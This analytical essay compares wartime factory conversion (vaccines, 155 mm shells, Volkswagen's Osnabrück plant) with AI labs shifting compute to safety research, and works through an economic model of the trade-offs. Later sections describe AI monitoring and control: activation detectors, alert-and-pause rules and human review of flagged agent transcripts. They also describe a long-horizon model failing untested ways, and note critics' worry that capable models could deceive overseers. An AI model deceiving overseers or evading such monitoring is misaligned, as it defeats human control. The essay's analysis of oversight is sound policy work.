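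The factories could not immediately buy everything they needed. Manufacturers told GAO that they waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that usually shipped within one week. By December 2020 officials had put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies. An official quoted by DVIDS, the American military's media service, compared the ratings to "head-of-the-line" privileges. The programme's lawyer, Gregory Gillette, said that officials considered the knock-on effects before approving each rating. He also said that companies could use the ratings only for US government orders, although several had contracts to supply other countries too.

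In December 2020 the drug company Horizon Therapeutics announced a shortage of Tepezza, its medicine for an eye disease that can threaten sight. Its contract manufacturer, Catalent, had cancelled production slots to make room for government-ordered vaccines, and the shortage lasted for several months. The rating gave Catalent no additional capacity, so the vaccine moved ahead partly by making Horizon's patients wait.

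### American artillery shells since 2022

The standard Western artillery shell is 155 mm in diameter. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States gave Ukraine more than three million of them, far more than its factories could replace. The Army raised output, but its targets kept moving further away:

| Date | American output per month | Target at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | About 14,000 | |
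| 2023 | 28,000 to 30,000 | 90,000 by early 2025 |
| Second half of 2024 | 40,000 | 100,000 by late 2025 |
| July 2025 | 40,000 | 100,000 by mid-2026 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | 100,000, already overdue |

The 2023 target comes from the Polish research institute OSW, and the 2024 and 2025 figures come from Minadeo (2025), *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*. The last figure comes from a Pentagon inspector general's report of July 2026. In February, however, the Army's head of acquisition, Brent Ingraham, had told Congress that the Army could make 56,000 shells a month, according to Breaking Defense's *Army official ‘not happy’ as Mesquite facility’s 155mm production lags* (2026). The two figures may differ because Ingraham meant capacity, while the inspectors counted output. On either figure, the Army had missed its target by a wide margin.

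### Shell bodies, explosives and propellant

One factory forges and machines the steel body, and another fills it with explosive. The gun crew then needs a separate propellant charge to fire it. The inspectors found that bodies were the limiting factor, as Army Times (2026) reported. The figures for each plant come from Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026):

| Plant | Bodies planned per month | Made per month, March 2026 |
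|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | About 46,000 |

The plants' combined monthly output of shell bodies exceeded the Army's output of finished shells by about 10,000. Some of that gap may be the normal delay between forging and filling, but it suggests that bodies were not the only constraint on production in March.

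The failure at Mesquite is surprising because General Dynamics had made shell bodies at Scranton for 20 years. The Army gave the company the Mesquite work in November 2022. General Dynamics proposed to buy equipment designed for an older shell, the M107, and adapt it for the slightly longer and heavier M795. Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, reports that officials knew the process was unproven but accepted the risk because the machines were available and they expected adapting them to be faster than buying a new line.

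General Dynamics was missing milestones within seven months. The plant opened in May 2024, and by March 2026 the Army had spent $469 million without receiving one usable shell body. The company has since agreed to invest a reported $200 million of its own money and replace the Turkish supplier's equipment. The Army now plans on 20,000 bodies a month from Mesquite and another 9,000 from other suppliers by December 2028.

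GM had copied Ventec's ventilator and much of Ventec's method for making it. The Mesquite plant was making an established product with machinery intended for a different one, so its engineers had to invent the process. In 1942, Geschelin had raised the same problem with Reuther's count of convertible machines.

The Army expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. One of the new plants, in Kansas, will handle 12,000 a month, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*. But if the plants that make shell bodies reach only the 71,000 a month planned without Mesquite, almost half of that filling capacity will go unused.

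Explosives and propellant are made in chemical plants, and a metalworking company cannot easily convert its factory into one. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986. The EU gave the Norwegian company Chemring Nobel €66.7 million to more than double its explosives capacity (European Commission, 2025). An upgraded American propellant plant that opened in spring 2026 should more than double its output to 80,000 containers of charges a month, according to DCMA's *Lexington leaders attend grand opening of upgraded munitions facility* (2026).

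### Europe and the demand for long contracts

European output grew much more. OSW estimated the EU's total capacity early in the war at 230,000 shells a year, or about 19,000 a month, while Ukraine was firing 25,000 to 40,000 a week. In February 2026 the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said Europe was making more than two million a year, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026). That is about 167,000 a month, more than four times the American figure for March. But this is a round number from a politician, and European officials often quote capacity rather than shells produced.

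Higher output did not guarantee deliveries to Ukraine. In March 2023 the EU promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, but had supplied about half by the deadline. A later plan to provide two million for 2026 was also short of its target, as the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, admitted (*EU has failed to gather 2m shells for Ukraine for 2026*).

The EU's 2023 ammunition law relied on financial incentives, providing €500 million to help companies expand capacity and clear bottlenecks, as OSW's *ASAP* (2023) explains. The Commission's draft would also have let it impose priority orders on firms, but negotiators removed that power.

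Subsidies were not enough for manufacturers, who had received few orders for 30 years and expected demand to fall again after the war. In December 2024 Kubilius warned that Europe was unlikely to increase production without long-term contracts, according to the Kyiv Independent's *EU to produce 2 million artillery shells in 2025*. Suppose a new line costs $90 million and makes 100,000 shells a year, earning $300 per shell after running costs. The company needs three years of full orders to recover its investment. If the government orders only one year's output, $60 million of that investment is at risk. The manufacturers who refused to sign contracts in the summer of 1940 faced a similar risk.

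Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, did get a long contract. It broke ground on a shell plant at Unterlüß early in 2024, and that June the German government signed a framework agreement for ammunition worth up to €8.5 billion. *Rheinmetall opens 155 mm artillery shell plant in Unterlüß* (Fiorenza) reports that the plant began test production about 15 months after work started. Rheinmetall (2025) planned to make 25,000 shells in 2025, 140,000 in 2026 and up to 350,000 a year from 2027. So even with an experienced maker, a familiar product and a committed buyer, the schedule is about three years, close to the 31 months that new American aircraft plants averaged in the 1940s.

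Companies were still adding capacity in late 2026. Two companies in Germany's Diehl group opened a new line for shell bodies on 10 November (hartpunkt, *Diehl Metall und Diehl Defence weihen neue Produktionslinie für Hüllen von 155-mm-Artilleriegeschossen*, 2026). In the United States, GAO found that month that the Pentagon still had no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to the forces' needs (Peck, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*, 2026). Without such a plan, a manufacturer has little basis for predicting how many shells the government will want in five years.

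### Volkswagen's Osnabrück plant

Europe's carmakers have spare factories and its governments want more weapons, but converting a car plant is still slow. On 7 September 2026, Volkswagen, the state of Lower Saxony and the Israeli investor Aurelius Capital reached an understanding on a possible sale of Volkswagen's Osnabrück plant, according to hartpunkt's *VW-Werk in Osnabrück soll Technologie für Luftverteidigung produzieren* (2026). The buyers intend to turn it into a defence centre over several years, starting with air-defence systems from Rafael, the Israeli maker of Iron Dome. News.at's *VW-Werk in Osnabrück wird Rüstungsstandort* (2026) described it as the first German car plant to become an arms site.

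This was an agreement about a potential sale, and the plant had not produced any weapons. Volkswagen will end car production there in summer 2027, and the plan is meant to secure 1,400 of the 1,800 jobs, according to BRF's *VW-Werk Osnabrück soll Rüstungsstandort werden*. Like the empty Detroit factory where Packard built aircraft engines, Osnabrück will be free for arms work because nobody will be making cars there. Converting it would therefore not show that a carmaker will give up profitable production for defence.

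### The cases compared

The table counts months from the contract or public appeal, except at Unterlüß, where it counts from the start of construction.

| Case | Closeness to earlier product | Prior capacity | Buyer's commitment | Compulsion | Months to first unit | Months to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM with Ventec | New to GM, established at Ventec | Small maker, idle car company | 30,000 machines | Priority rating | About 1 | About 5, to finish the order |
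| UK ventilator challenge | Existing or modified designs | Small makers, large manufacturers | Costs covered, even for failures | None | About 1 | 4.6, including purchases abroad |
| Covid vaccines | New product | Some existing plant, much of it new to the product | Orders before approval | Priority ratings on supplies | About 5 | About 8, as scheduled |
| Rheinmetall, Unterlüß | Same product | Experienced maker, new plant | Long framework agreement | None | 15, in tests | About 36, as planned |
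| General Dynamics, Mesquite | Almost the same product | Experienced maker, unproven process | $469 million | At most a routine rating | None after 40 | None after 40 |
| Volkswagen, Osnabrück | Very different | Car plant closing in 2027 | No sale completed | None | None yet | No date set |

Whether someone had already made the product by the same process mattered more than how closely it matched what the factory made before. The slowest of the shell projects had almost the closest match. Ventilator makers already had a working process, so the carmakers mainly had to add assembly workers, suppliers and space. Scale also helped the carmakers, because workers can assemble 30,000 ventilators by hand at benches, while a plant making 30,000 steel shell bodies every month needs forges and heavy machine tools that take years to order, install and get working.

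## What an AI lab can redirect, and how fast

An AI lab can switch its chips from one job to another within hours, since they stay in the same data centre and only the program changes. Getting useful safety research out of those chips takes much longer, because the lab also needs projects that are ready to run, people who can direct those projects and AI agents that it can safely leave running.

### How labs divide their compute now

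Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five large developers were using at the end of 2025. Epoch, a research group, converts each lab's chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip:

| Lab | Median estimate, in H100 equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
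| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research and development, which includes training. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A lab that takes compute from capability research would therefore cancel many experiments as well as delay a major model.

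We know much less about how labs divide research compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, estimates that about 6 percent of the company's AI research and development compute went to safety research in the week of 13 to 20 July.

News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-led research. A Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes it as the safety share within AI-led research. If EconoTimes is right, agents used only a small part of Anthropic's research compute in July. If IT之家 is right, safety's share of AI-led research was twice its share of Anthropic's research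 overall.

The 6 percent is a cautious estimate. IT之家 reports that Anthropic left out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute used to run its safety classifiers, which screen for misuse. Safety research also tends to need less compute than frontier training, so its share of compute can be smaller than its share of the effort.

One week is also a short sample. If a training run that used 30 percent of the research compute had ended the week before and nothing had replaced it, the same safety work would have made up 8.6 percent of the compute in use, even though the lab had not moved any chips to safety.

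### Moving chips

An AI lab can move chips from one kind of AI research to another with little loss of value. In the registration statement for its planned share sale, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", which it can use to serve customers, support its own work, or do research and develop new models. The economist Li Gan quotes this passage in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a paper on who should fund safety compute. Companies can also redirect compute to rivals, as SpaceX does by renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

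But Anthropic also warned investors that, if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly. The pool is less uniform than the phrase suggests, for several reasons:

- **Chip types differ.** According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Amazon's Trainium2 chips plausibly made up over half of Anthropic's fleet, by power, in late 2025, and the rest were Google and Nvidia chips. Engineers may have to adapt a safety experiment written for one type before it runs well on another.
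- **Partners run some of the chips.** Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve labs' models to their own cloud customers, and a lab may be unable to switch that capacity to research. It came to roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025.
- **Some idle chips have a purpose.** Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count spares, downtime and newly installed racks as idle compute. A lab that gave its spares to safety teams would have nothing to replace failed chips with in a large training run.

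The lab also has to pay for its chips however it uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, while Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that its customers can leave at any time. Moving a rented chip to safety research therefore adds little to the lab's bills, but the lab gives up the revenue or capability research that the chip would otherwise have produced.

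Stopping a training run is cheap if the lab means to resume it. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and everything else needed to continue training. If a run uses 100,000 chips and saves a checkpoint every hour, stopping it at a random moment wastes an average of half an hour of work, or 50,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $100,000, a trivial sum for a frontier lab. A carmaker that broke its machines out of their foundations would have to pay far more to reverse the decision.

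The remaining steps take anything from a day to several years:

| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Stop a training run and keep its progress | Minutes to hours |
| Start a safety job that is ready to run | Hours to days |
| Adapt code to another type of chip | Weeks |
| Build and test a secure environment for agents | Weeks |
| Make researchers from another field productive | Months |
| Bring newly sold chips into operation | 6 weeks to 6 months |
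| Wait for a long-term lease to end | Years |

The estimate for new chips is Epoch AI's range for the delay between Nvidia selling a chip and its first use. The estimate for secure environments comes from OpenAI's experience in 2026, and the other estimates are rough judgements.

### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

The closest real case to a sudden redirection came after OpenAI's security breach in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, explains what the company stopped.

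OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research-cluster jobs that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

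Restarting took longer than stopping. OpenAI restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each workload separately. Four weeks after disclosing the breach, it still had a significant number of workloads waiting to move into more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which means the pause had interrupted safety research too. A sudden stop can delay the safety research it is supposed to make time for, because that research runs on the same clusters as the work being stopped.

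OpenAI did not say how it used the freed chips. It used some compute for smaller training runs and tests of its safeguards, but did not say how much. The pause is therefore good evidence that a lab can stop important training quickly, but is only weak evidence of how fast it can convert that capacity to safety research.

Some compute went to a new monitoring system. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

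OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it covers, which is much less than 20 percent of the company's total. A lab with 12,000 chips for monitored agents would use 10,000 to run the agents and 2,000 to monitor them. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the overhead. A lab could honestly count all 2,000 monitoring chips as safety compute, though they produce no new research. It could therefore keep a promise to devote a certain share of its compute to "safety" largely by running safeguards it needs anyway.

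### Moving researchers

Researchers are more specialized than chips. An engineer who keeps large training runs going can do the same for a safety experiment almost immediately, and someone who builds capability tests can probably learn to build tests for dangerous behaviour in a few weeks. It takes more experience to judge whether a model is hiding its aims, or whether a promising method would still work on a much more capable model.

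Experienced people also have to train the newcomers. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, each of whom can train one colleague at a time, and the training takes three months. If the lab transfers 300 people at once, 100 of them are ready after three months. The 200 researchers can then train the other 200, who are ready after six months. Meanwhile, the original 100 do less of their own research. The aircraft companies of the 1940s had the same trouble building up their management.

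On these figures, a six-week delay like the one Anthropic announced in November would be long enough to run safety projects that were already prepared, but it would end before most of the transferred researchers could contribute much.

### Moving AI agents

A lab can give an agent a new task by writing new instructions, so agents, unlike people, need no retraining period. They are also becoming a much larger part of the workforce. IT之家 reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans were involved in all of the measured work.

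Anthropic based this index on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, sorted into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model judged how automated it was. Using a Claude model to grade the work of Claude models is a reason for some caution about the exact percentage, but the rise since February is too large for modest grading errors to explain.

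Outside evidence also suggests that agents have become much more useful. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of the acceleration came from AI.

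Much safety research is not well specified. An agent can run a thousand variations of an experiment once someone has decided what to measure, but the hard part is often deciding what would count as evidence that a model is trustworthy. For agents, specificity therefore depends mainly on whether the new task has a clear test of success, and less on whether its subject is close to their old work.

Agents also have to be safe to run unsupervised. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work for long periods. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. The company withdrew access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access. A lab that planned to use such a model for safety research would have lost that labour without warning.

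### How much extra capacity safety research can absorb

Absorptive capacity is how much extra money, staff or equipment an organization can use well within a given time. For safety research, it depends on having projects ready to start, supervisors, and AI labour that can be trusted. If any of these runs out, extra chips help little, just as extra steel did little for a shipyard without valves.

The most encouraging evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. Anthropic gave nine Claude agents an open-ended safety research problem, and the agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings on a common forum. After 800 hours of combined work, or less than four days each, they had closed 97 percent of the performance gap that the task measured, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Two human researchers had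 closed 23 percent in a week. Compute for the agents cost about $18,000.

This is a large advantage in speed and cost, and makes it much more plausible that a lab could use a sudden increase in compute. But people had chosen the problem and the score in advance, so the experiment is weak evidence of how agents would do on questions where nobody knows what to score.

The low cost also creates a staffing problem. Suppose a lab has 1.2 million H100 equivalents, about Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025, and uses half of them for research. Raising the safety share of its research chips from 6 to 20 percent would free 84,000 chips for safety work. At $2 per chip-hour, those chips are worth about $4 million a day, enough for over 1,500 projects like the April experiment each week. If a researcher needed two days to frame each question and check the answer, the lab would need more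 than 600 researchers for those tasks alone.

The lab could reduce this burden by running larger projects. A safety experiment that trains its own large model can occupy thousands of chips with only a few people in charge. Agents can also check one another's work, but people then see only a tiny part of it, as they already do with monitoring. Each week Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers, according to IT之家.

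Some critics reject automated safety research altogether. They argue that a model too weak to be dangerous can't solve the hard problems of alignment, while a model strong enough to solve them could deceive the people relying on it. This objection is strongest for open-ended theoretical work, where a wrong answer may look convincing. It is weaker for jobs such as finding flaws in a monitoring system, since a person can confirm a flaw even if they couldn't have found it themselves. The April result also counts against the claim that current models are too weak to contribute anything.

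Even with enough supervisors, giving safety more compute would probably bring diminishing returns. Gan's model assumes that some safety progress needs no dedicated compute and that the rest rises with the square root of safety's share of compute, so quadrupling that share would only double the rest. Nobody has measured the true relationship, and returns could be higher than the model assumes if agents keep improving, or lower if good projects are scarce.

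### Where the wartime comparison holds

The comparison between labs and wartime factories rests on four premises:

| Premise | Wartime industry | AI labs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms can move capacity | Yes, but often only after months of retooling | Chips in hours or days, staff in months |
| A buyer defines the product | Yes, though the armed services kept changing their minds | Mostly no |
| Officials can count the output | Yes, though counts could mislead | They can count compute but not the value of findings |
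| Rivals move together | Yes, once the government had stopped car production | No |

The first premise holds better for labs than it did for factories. A lab doesn't have to cut new dies, and it can resume its old work from a checkpoint. A lab can therefore also reverse a commitment as quickly as it carried it out, whereas Chrysler could not have quietly returned to making cars within days.

The second fails for most safety research, because nobody can specify an aligned model as the Army could specify a tank. It holds for some narrower products. OpenAI set a definite standard for its monitoring, including the 30-minute alert, and had started running the system within weeks. A government or a group of labs could order other work of this kind, such as secure test environments, and pay on delivery. Because these products are the easiest for a lab to specify, it would be tempted to neglect more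 fundamental research.

The inputs to safety research are easier to measure than its outputs. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But someone still has to decide which uses of compute count as safety research. Dean and Larsen would count any work that noticeably improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety, though they concede that the boundary is hard to define. Their rule makes it harder to relabel existing work as safety research, but it would also exclude some valuable safety research. Whichever rule a lab adopts, outsiders would need a way to audit its figures.

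The last premise is the furthest from being true. Constantin reported that when OpenAI paused some of its training, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's October filing to mean that it would admit outside evaluators unilaterally but would pace development only if the whole industry did. Anthropic's November delay suggests that a lab can manage a short delay on its own, but no lab has yet moved a large part of its research compute to safety while its rivals carried on.

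## Who gives up the compute: customers or capability research

Labs commit to most of their compute years in advance, so the total is roughly fixed in the short run. A lab that wants more compute for safety research must take it from customers or from capability research.

Customers would lose service immediately, whereas American drivers in 1942 could keep driving the cars they already owned. Compute is already short. Google limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because it had too little compute, according to *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026). *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Some AI developers, however, have leased more compute than they need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

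Taking compute from capability research spares today's customers but delays better models. The delay also costs the lab revenue. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*).

### Gan's model

Earlier economic models left out customers as a source of safety compute. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), for example, competing developers divide their spending between safety and performance. In a November 2026 paper, Gan adds customers and examines whether they lose less service when the compute is taken from them or from capability research, given the same reduction in danger.

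The model has one lab, and a regulator who decides how it uses its compute. The regulator wants to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. The model covers a "takeoff period", from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms top human experts in every field. It has four main equations:

x + s + i = 1

Pace of capability growth = φ × (x × K)^ε

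Monthly gain in safety knowledge = σ × y

Danger per month = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| x, s, i | Shares of compute for capability research, safety research and customers | 50, 5 and 45 percent at the start |
| K | The lab's total compute | Doubles every six months |
| ε | How strongly the pace responds to compute | 0.5 |
| φ | How much the current model helps with research | Rises tenfold over the period |
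| S | Stock of safety knowledge | Starts at zero |
| σ | Knowledge gained per month with a 5 percent safety share | 0.086 |
| y | Speed of learning compared with a 5 percent share | ½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5 percent) |
| h | Danger from each month spent at a given capability | Rises with capability |
| k | Danger from each step up in capability | Rises with capability |

The regulator also has two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

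Safety knowledge, S, reduces all later danger by the same proportion. A year of learning at the 5 percent share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts later danger by 64 percent. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total danger over the whole period.

Slowing capability research lets a lab learn more about safety before it reaches each level of capability, but it also keeps the lab at each dangerous level for longer. On Gan's assumptions, the benefit of the extra learning outweighs the danger of the extra time. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research would increase the danger.

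### What the scenario gives

The main inputs come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offered them "for the sake of example". In its example, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which strict risk limits would reduce to about 40 percent. Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to calculate how productive safety research is. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well, so its results are not evidence that it does.

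Suppose first that customers provide all the extra compute. Gan assumes the value of their service rises with the square root of the compute they get. If their share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, they lose 22 percent of their compute but only 11.5 percent of the service's value, which is the limit. Safety research then gets 14.8 percent of the lab's compute, and capability research keeps its 50 percent.

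| Rule | Safety share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5 percent throughout | 75 percent |
| Constant share | 14.8 percent throughout | 57.7 percent |
| Two stages | 25.8 percent for about 12 months, then 5 percent | 52.1 percent |
| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5 percent by about month 15 | 51.0 percent |

The last three rules take the same total amount of service from customers, and none delays any model. Taking the compute early works better because knowledge gained in the first months protects against all later danger, and three-quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months. Early service is also worth less, because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models then.

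These results depend heavily on the inputs. If the 12-month pause reduced the risk only to 50 percent, the risk would be 62.9 percent with a constant share and 58.1 percent with the twelve-stage rule. If the chance of catastrophe started at 25 percent instead of 75, the results would be 16.3 and 13.8 percent.

The case for spending early also assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the number of chips. If so, researchers learn as much from one percent of the lab's compute in the first month as in the thirteenth, when one percent is four times as many chips. The AI Futures Project thinks that time gained late in the takeoff period is much more valuable, because smarter AIs can then help with alignment. Gan calculates that the lab should shift compute from customers to safety as it goes along only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive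 over the period. Such a rise is quite possible if AI agents take over most of the research.

The model also assumes, unrealistically, that safety research can use any amount of compute immediately. A lab that followed the twelve-stage rule would have to increase its safety compute about sevenfold on the first day, but new safety researchers take months to become productive. Labs would probably achieve less than the early gain in the table unless they had prepared projects and supervisors in advance.

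### The funding threshold

Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute depends on how many chips customers can use once the takeoff period ends and the lab no longer needs those chips for capability research. If customers can use all the freed chips, their share of the compute rises from 45 to 95 percent, so slowing research hurts them a lot by delaying that increase. If they can use none, their share stays at 45 percent, and slowing research only delays their access to better models.

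The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute to safety, starting from the constant share of 14.8 percent. I converted Gan's service index into percentages of the services customers would receive during the takeoff period at full speed.

| Source of the compute | Reduction in H | Services lost | Reduction in H per 1 percent of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.26 percent | 0.026 |
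| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed chips later | 0.041 | 2.11 percent | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if they can use none | 0.041 | 1.18 percent | 0.035 |

Taking a percentage point of compute from capability research always reduces danger more than taking it from customers, because it also gives the lab more time to learn. But the lab loses less this way only if customers' share after the takeoff period is below 63.5 percent, the funding threshold; above that, it loses less by taking the point from customers.

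The threshold rises if capability research starts with a larger share of the lab's compute. One percentage point is then a smaller fraction of the research compute, so removing it causes less delay. Customers also start with less, so losing a point hurts them more. When capability research has more than about 64 percent of the compute, the threshold exceeds 95 percent, the most that customers could receive, so taking compute from capability research does less harm whatever happens to the freed chips. (This 64 percent is close to the original threshold of 63.5 percent only by coincidence.) When capability research has less than 42 percent, taking compute from customers does less harm even if they can use none of the freed chips.

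Gan points out that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that Anthropic should slow capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

The threshold is even more sensitive to how quickly extra service loses value for customers. Gan's square root is an exponent of 0.5. Raising the exponent to 0.75 lowers the threshold to 43 percent, which means customers should always give up the compute. At 0.25 the threshold is 240 percent, and capability research should always give up some. Short-run estimates of demand for AI services imply an exponent close to zero, which favours slowing research, though customers may respond differently over several years. A higher limit on lost services also favours slowing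 research, because each further cut hurts customers more.

### How much a larger safety share slows capability research

Suppose a lab raises safety from 6 to 25 percent of its research compute, keeping the total fixed and leaving customers alone. Capability research falls from 94 to 75 percent of the research compute. With an exponent of one half, its new pace is

√(75 ÷ 94) = 0.893

of the old one, so capability research slows by about 11 percent. Safety compute more than quadruples, and by Gan's formula for learning, with the lab's original safety share as the baseline, safety knowledge grows about 52 percent faster.

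An 11 percent slowdown would stretch an 18-month takeoff period to about 20.2 months if compute stayed constant. In Gan's scenario, compute keeps doubling every six months, so the slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage and the period lasts only 19.3 months.

The slowdown depends heavily on the exponent. Capability research would slow by about 7 percent if the exponent were 0.3, and by 20 percent if the pace were proportional to compute. Larger cuts also slow research more per unit of compute removed. Dean and Larsen give an example of pacing in which capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of all compute. With an exponent of one half, that would slow it by 45 percent.

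The lab could instead take the same chips from customers. If it had been splitting its compute evenly between customers and research, customers' share would fall from 50 to 40.5 percent of the total, and the value of their service would fall by 10 percent.

### Revenue, rivals and spillovers

The lab in Gan's model does what the regulator decides and has no interests of its own. A real lab that cuts service loses revenue but still has to pay for its chips. Gan measures service by an index rather than in dollars, so the threshold does not show whether taking compute from customers or from capability research would cost the lab less.

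A lab may well prefer to cut service even when the threshold favours slowing research. Anthropic says in its registration statement that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. Gan infers that the company values using a chip for research more than the revenue it would earn from customers. Mowshowitz reads the same filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself. If a lab like this promises only a certain share of its compute for safety, it can keep its promise by cutting service, without slowing capability research.

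The model accounts for rivals only through its 12-month deadline. Gan adds them in a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), in which three labs compete for a commercial prize and arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, so each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds by going faster but keeps the whole advantage of being early.

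| Case | Capability research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race, with 5 percent for safety | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| All three must give 25 percent to safety | 75 percent | 53.6 percent |
| One lab almost stops capability research | 0.06 percent at that lab, 35 percent at the others | 57 percent |
| All three almost stop | 0.06 percent | 6 percent |

When every lab has to spend more on safety, each month of delay prevents less danger, so the labs race harder. In the second case they use all their remaining compute for capability research and none for customers. This result is exaggerated because the labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers. When one lab almost stops on its own, the reduction in risk is only 27 percent of what it is when all three almost stop.

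Gan set the strength of the competition so that the labs would start by using 50 percent of their compute for capability research. The paper therefore illustrates how a race could undo part of a safety requirement, but does not measure how strongly real labs respond to one another. It does identify a weakness in the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord requires safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

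The slowdown is smaller if safety work also advances capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes in its projections that giving 25 percent of compute to safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent used directly for capability research, or a fifth as much per chip. Under this assumption, the compute that effectively advances capabilities in the worked example falls from 95.2 to 80 percent of the research total, and capability research slows by 8 percent instead of 11.

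Gan tested how much this uncertainty matters when a regulator has to fix the shares in advance, comparing the fixed shares with the best constant shares for each of 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten versions where safety work did not advance capabilities, the fixed shares raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points, given the 11.5 percent limit on lost services. When safety work did advance capabilities, the difference was as much as 5.9 points. A regulator who knew about the spillover could have given safety a larger share, because the work would have caused less delay and customers would have lost less service.

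## When a promise to redirect compute is credible

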